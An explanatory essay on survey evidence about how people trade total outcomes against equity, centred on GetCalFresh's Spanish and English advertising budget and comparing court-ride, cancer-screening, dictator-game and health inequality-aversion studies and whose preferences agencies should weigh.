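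The other is that the regression counts only people who move all the way to the end of the frontier. If English take-up starts 3.6 times as high as Spanish take-up in both settings, the isoelastic formula predicts that doubling the price will move only people with an aversion between about 0.9 and 1.4 to the point with the highest total. Someone with an aversion of 2 would lower the Spanish share from about 15 per cent to about 11, a change the regression would not count.

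The comparisons between the highest total and parity are more sensitive. In these, the steeper trade-off raised support for the highest total by 6 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans. Either change could be due to chance, but both are in the direction we would expect if people care how steep the trade-off is. In the invented settings, too, fewer people chose the option with the most English speakers when it meant giving up six Spanish speakers, rather than one, for each English speaker gained.

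However, the most popular option among Democrats was the one nearest parity in both settings. People who weigh equity against total applicants should choose less equity when it means losing more applicants, unless they are very averse to inequality. A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told everyone what the fair share was. A later question described a man called Steve, who always chose the option closest to 23 per cent because he wanted a "fair" number of Spanish speakers, and his opponent, Bob, who always chose the option with the most applicants because he thought language shouldn't matter.

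It seems likely that many Democrats chose the parity option because it matched the benchmark they were given, while some other respondents, particularly Republicans, considered the loss in total outcomes. The survey could have tested this by giving some people a different benchmark, or none. The right benchmark for San Diego is uncertain, and could be 18 or 33 per cent depending on whom it counts. If people's preferred option changed with the benchmark, an agency could not use their answers to defend 23 per cent in particular.

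### Half the rides, and a test for everyone

The court-ride poll has a similar problem. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans to imagine a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live further from the courthouse, so driving them there costs more. Respondents saw a graphic of possible allocations, including one with the most court appearances and one with parity.

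The vast majority gave up some appearances to provide more rides to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients. Opinions varied widely within each party, and more Democrats than Republicans wanted to go beyond parity.

Parity here requires half the rides, but half is also the middle of the scale from no rides to all of them, and the answer people tend to give when they aren't sure. The researchers showed the options in ascending order to some people and descending order to others, which guards against favouring whichever comes first but not against favouring the middle. The advertising survey is a better test in this respect, because parity there was at 23 per cent. The poll is also too small to show that the parties agree.

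An older experiment found that many people prefer a different point, the one where everyone gets help. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer. The budget could give everyone a cheap test and save 1,000 lives, or give half of them a better test and save 1,100. Fifty-six per cent of prospective jurors chose the cheap test, as did 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making. Most of those who chose it gave equity as their reason.

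Yet if a lottery decided who got the better test, everyone's chance of being saved would be a tenth higher than with the cheap one. People who chose the cheap test either didn't think an equal chance was good enough or didn't trust the draw. Li, Wong and colleagues put the same question to 881 medical students and doctors around Boston in *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, and some of them worried about how to choose half the population fairly. In that survey, 36 per cent of students, 44 per cent of doctors in training and 53 per cent of practising physicians chose the cheap test.

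Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, then varied how many people each test could reach. The preference for the more widely available test was stronger when it covered the whole population than when it covered only half. If people only wanted to spread help more widely, reaching half the population instead of a smaller share should have appealed to them somewhat. Many seem to have been attracted by the word "everyone", much as Democrats in the advertising survey may have been by 23 per cent.

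Wording can also affect the answers. *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* describes a 1995 Australian survey in which 81 per cent said patients who are expensive to treat should have the same priority as those who are cheap to treat. When the alternative was to give patients who were cheaper to treat "some priority" instead of "priority", 70 per cent still chose equal priority. But the equal-priority option made an exception for extremely high costs, so even its supporters may have had a limit in mind.

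### Showing one person many prices

People seem much more sensitive to prices when they see several. In *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014), 1,002 people divided money between themselves and a stranger 50 times, with a different budget each time. The computer then picked one of the decisions and paid out the money.

Suppose you can keep up to 90 tokens or give a stranger up to 30, giving up three tokens for each one the stranger receives. In another round you can keep up to 30 or give away up to 90. Someone who wants equal payoffs chooses 22.5 tokens for each person in both rounds, and so spends three-quarters of the first budget on the stranger but only a quarter of the second. Someone who wants the highest total keeps all 90 in the first round and gives away all 90 in the second. Comparing rounds therefore shows whether a person leans towards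 equality or the total, separately from how selfish they are.

Most people's choices were close to consistent, meaning that some stable set of preferences could explain them. Fisman and colleagues summarised those preferences with a formula in which a higher *ρ* means more weight on the total. This is the isoelastic formula rewritten with *ρ* = 1 − *γ*, so an inequality aversion *γ* above 1 makes *ρ* negative, which counts as a focus on equality.

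By this test, 28 per cent of people were clearly focused on the total and 24 per cent on equality. Among the 330 who seemed to value the stranger's money as much as their own, 120 were focused on the total and 63 on equality. On the San Diego line, someone with an aversion of 1 would put only 5 per cent of the budget into the Spanish campaign. If people made the same trade-off between language groups as they do between themselves and a stranger, most of those 120 would choose a nearly all-English budget.

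People may well treat strangers in an experiment differently from groups that share a public budget, since the strangers have no history of unequal access to public services. But people's preferences seem fairly stable over time. *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2023) found that a person's choices in 2013 strongly predicted their choices in 2016.

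This suggests an easy improvement to surveys like the one about advertising. The researchers could show each person several frontiers instead of one, varying how much the total outcome falls for a given gain in equity, and see whether the person's favourite point moves. Someone who has seen only one such trade-off has nothing to compare it with. Letting people choose any point on a frontier would also help. Guth and Munro, in *Preferences for efficiency and redistribution*, object that when an experimenter picks the options in advance, people can't express a preference for anything else.

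### Smaller gaps or better results for the worse-off?

Even people who want equity may mean different things by it. Meier, Davis and Xu, in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, described a fictional school district to about 1,600 Americans. They randomly varied the district's overall pass rate, the pass rate of its low-income students and its spending per student, and asked people to rate the district.

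People rated the district as more equitable when more low-income students passed, but their equity ratings hardly changed when more students passed overall, even though this widened the gap between low-income students and everyone else. Adding a measure of the gap did not improve the prediction of these ratings. People seem to have judged equity by how well the disadvantaged students did, which would give them little reason to support levelling down.

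Meier and colleagues conclude that the public values both effectiveness and equity and is unwilling to trade one for the other. This goes beyond their evidence, because no participant had to choose between districts or divide a budget. People can value each separately and still give up some of one for the other when they can't have both.

In *Identifying Preferences for Equal College Access, Income, and Income Equality*, Lara and Shores made people choose between two imaginary societies. Judging by those choices, people would give up $4,984 of average income to raise college enrolment by 14 percentage points, but only $1,168 to narrow the enrolment gap between rich and poor by 8 points. That is about $356 per point for higher enrolment and $146 per point for a smaller gap.

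Some people go further and level down. *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality* (Comerford et al., 2023) notes that a minority in earlier health surveys chose as if an extra year of life for the most privileged made society worse off. It isn't clear whether they believe this or were using an abstract question to protest against inequality.

### Large numbers from health surveys

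Health economists have gone furthest in turning such answers into numbers that agencies can use. In *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues surveyed American adults in 2023 about dividing health gains between better-off and worse-off groups. According to a summary of the paper, 88 per cent would give up some total health to reduce inequality, and the median inequality aversion was 12.12. At that level, a gain for the disadvantaged counts six to seven times as much as the same gain for the better-off.

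If this number is on the same scale as *γ*, as it appears to be, it would put about 38 per cent of the San Diego budget into the Spanish campaign, close to the 42 per cent needed for parity. But it would also mean that, starting from the all-English budget, one Spanish application is worth about five million English ones, which hardly anyone can believe. An aversion measured on small gaps can't safely be applied to large ones, because the formula raises the ratio between the groups to the twelfth power. A health gap of around 17 per cent gives a weight of six or seven, while the gap in take-up, which is more than 250 per cent, gives a weight in the millions.

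A single number can also hide disagreement. *Developing Direct Equity Weights for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2026) sorted American respondents into six groups with diverging views, and found that the strongest preference overall was for programmes that target no particular group. It concludes that researchers need to do more work on whether equity weights reflect what the public wants. People who prefer untargeted programmes might choose the all-English budget because it seems neutral.

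### Whose preferences should count

The answer depends on whom an agency asks. Prospective jurors and experts in medical decision-making differed by 15 points in the cancer-screening experiment, and Democrats and Republicans differed by about 20 points in the advertising survey. An agency that consulted only its own analysts, or only one party's voters, could make a different choice from the same frontier than one that consulted more widely.

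There is a good argument for giving extra weight to the views of the people the programme is for, because they know what an application is worth and have to live with the result. Koenecke and colleagues agree that these views are essential, but they didn't have the money to translate the survey into Spanish or aim it at people receiving food assistance. Past recipients and Hispanic Spanish speakers each answered much like everyone else. This is mildly reassuring, but Spanish speakers who answer surveys in English on Prolific are probably quite different from those who need a government form in Spanish.

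Asking the people affected doesn't settle the matter either, because some of them gain from a move towards parity and others lose. If each group voted for its own interests, the result would mostly reflect how many people the agency had invited from each. Members of the general public have less at stake, which makes them more impartial but also less informed.

The reversed settings showed that an agency can't assume respondents are impartial. It might reasonably refuse to count a preference for fewer Spanish speakers as an opinion about fairness. It could at least use reversed settings to estimate how common that preference is before treating a majority's answer as a mandate.

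Officials also have preferences about inequality, and they sometimes have bad incentives. *Health Inequality Aversion in China*, by He, Xin and colleagues, compares health officials with the public to test whether a person's job shapes their views on inequality. In *Health inequality preferences of decision makers and the general public*, Heckley, Norinder and Wengström (2026) have registered an experiment in which they will tell half of a group of decision-makers what the public prefers and see whether those decision-makers' choices move closer to it. They suggest that agreement between decision-makers and the public would make it easier to include inequality in decisions. It would make this easier politically, but officials and the public can agree on a division that is unfair to a minority.

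An agency should probably decide whom to ask before it sees any answers, and publish each group's results separately. Averaging the answers of Democrats and Republicans, or of English and Spanish speakers, requires choosing how much each group should count.

### What GetCalFresh did

After the study, GetCalFresh shifted its Google budget roughly to parity, which matches what Democrats preferred. Republicans as a whole would probably have chosen a smaller shift, at least at the higher price.

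GetCalFresh had helped 6.2 million people get food assistance by 2025, according to *Shoulder to Shoulder*, an interview published by Code for America, the non-profit that built the service. California had always meant to replace it with a system of its own, and now has one called BenefitsCal, which covers several benefits and languages. *GetCalFresh sunset*, a notice from the legal-aid organisation LSNC, says that GetCalFresh would stop sending applications to the state after 30 September 2025 but keep its website, digital advertisements and live chat.

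The advertisements can therefore still reach people, but people can no longer submit applications through GetCalFresh, the outcome plotted on the frontier. Redrawing the curve would require following people from the advertisement to BenefitsCal and counting the applications there. The costs could be quite different because some people may give up when they are sent to another website, and Spanish speakers may do so more or less often than English speakers.

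The 23 per cent benchmark also needs to be reviewed. Feeding San Diego's *2026 SNAP Benefit Changes* (2026) explains that from 1 April 2026 federal law limits food assistance to citizens and a few categories of non-citizens, such as lawful permanent residents. The poverty figures behind the benchmark include people who have lost their eligibility. Removing them could raise or lower the benchmark, depending on how many mainly speak Spanish.
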